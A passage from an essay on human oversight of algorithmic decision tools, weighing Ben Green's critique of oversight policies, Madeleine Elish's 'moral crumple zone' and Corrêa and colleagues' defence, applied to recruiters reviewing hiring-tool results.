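Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. He compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed tools, since officials can point to a human safeguard, and that they shift responsibility from those who chose the tools to the front-line staff who operate them.

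The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the person protects the system by absorbing the blame. The TechDispatch cites her work and warns against making reviewers scapegoats. In the example above, the employer could blame the recruiter for rejecting suitable women, even though it bought the tool and gave her 48 seconds per application.

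Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the proposal. His evidence and remedy concern government, and private employers have no equivalent of democratic approval. A law could still require these employers to test their oversight before relying on it, but none of the rules above clearly does.

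Corrêa and colleagues defend human oversight for reasons that depend less on how well people detect errors. Software cannot be legally liable, so someone has to answer for its results. A person can also consider circumstances that the tool does not account for, such as why an applicant was out of work for a year. They accept that the AI Act only partly achieves this and risks putting a disproportionate burden on the reviewer, whom they call the "last and weakest link".

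Their reply does not refute Green's first step, since someone can be accountable for a mistake they could not have noticed. It also matters who is accountable. Discrimination law already allows claims against employers, so naming a recruiter as the overseer may add little to what a candidate can claim, while making it easier for the employer to blame the recruiter. Oversight helps the candidate more directly if he can go to someone who can reopen the decision. For that, he needs to know that the employer used a tool, and that person needs the time and authority to reread the application, preferably without seeing the score.
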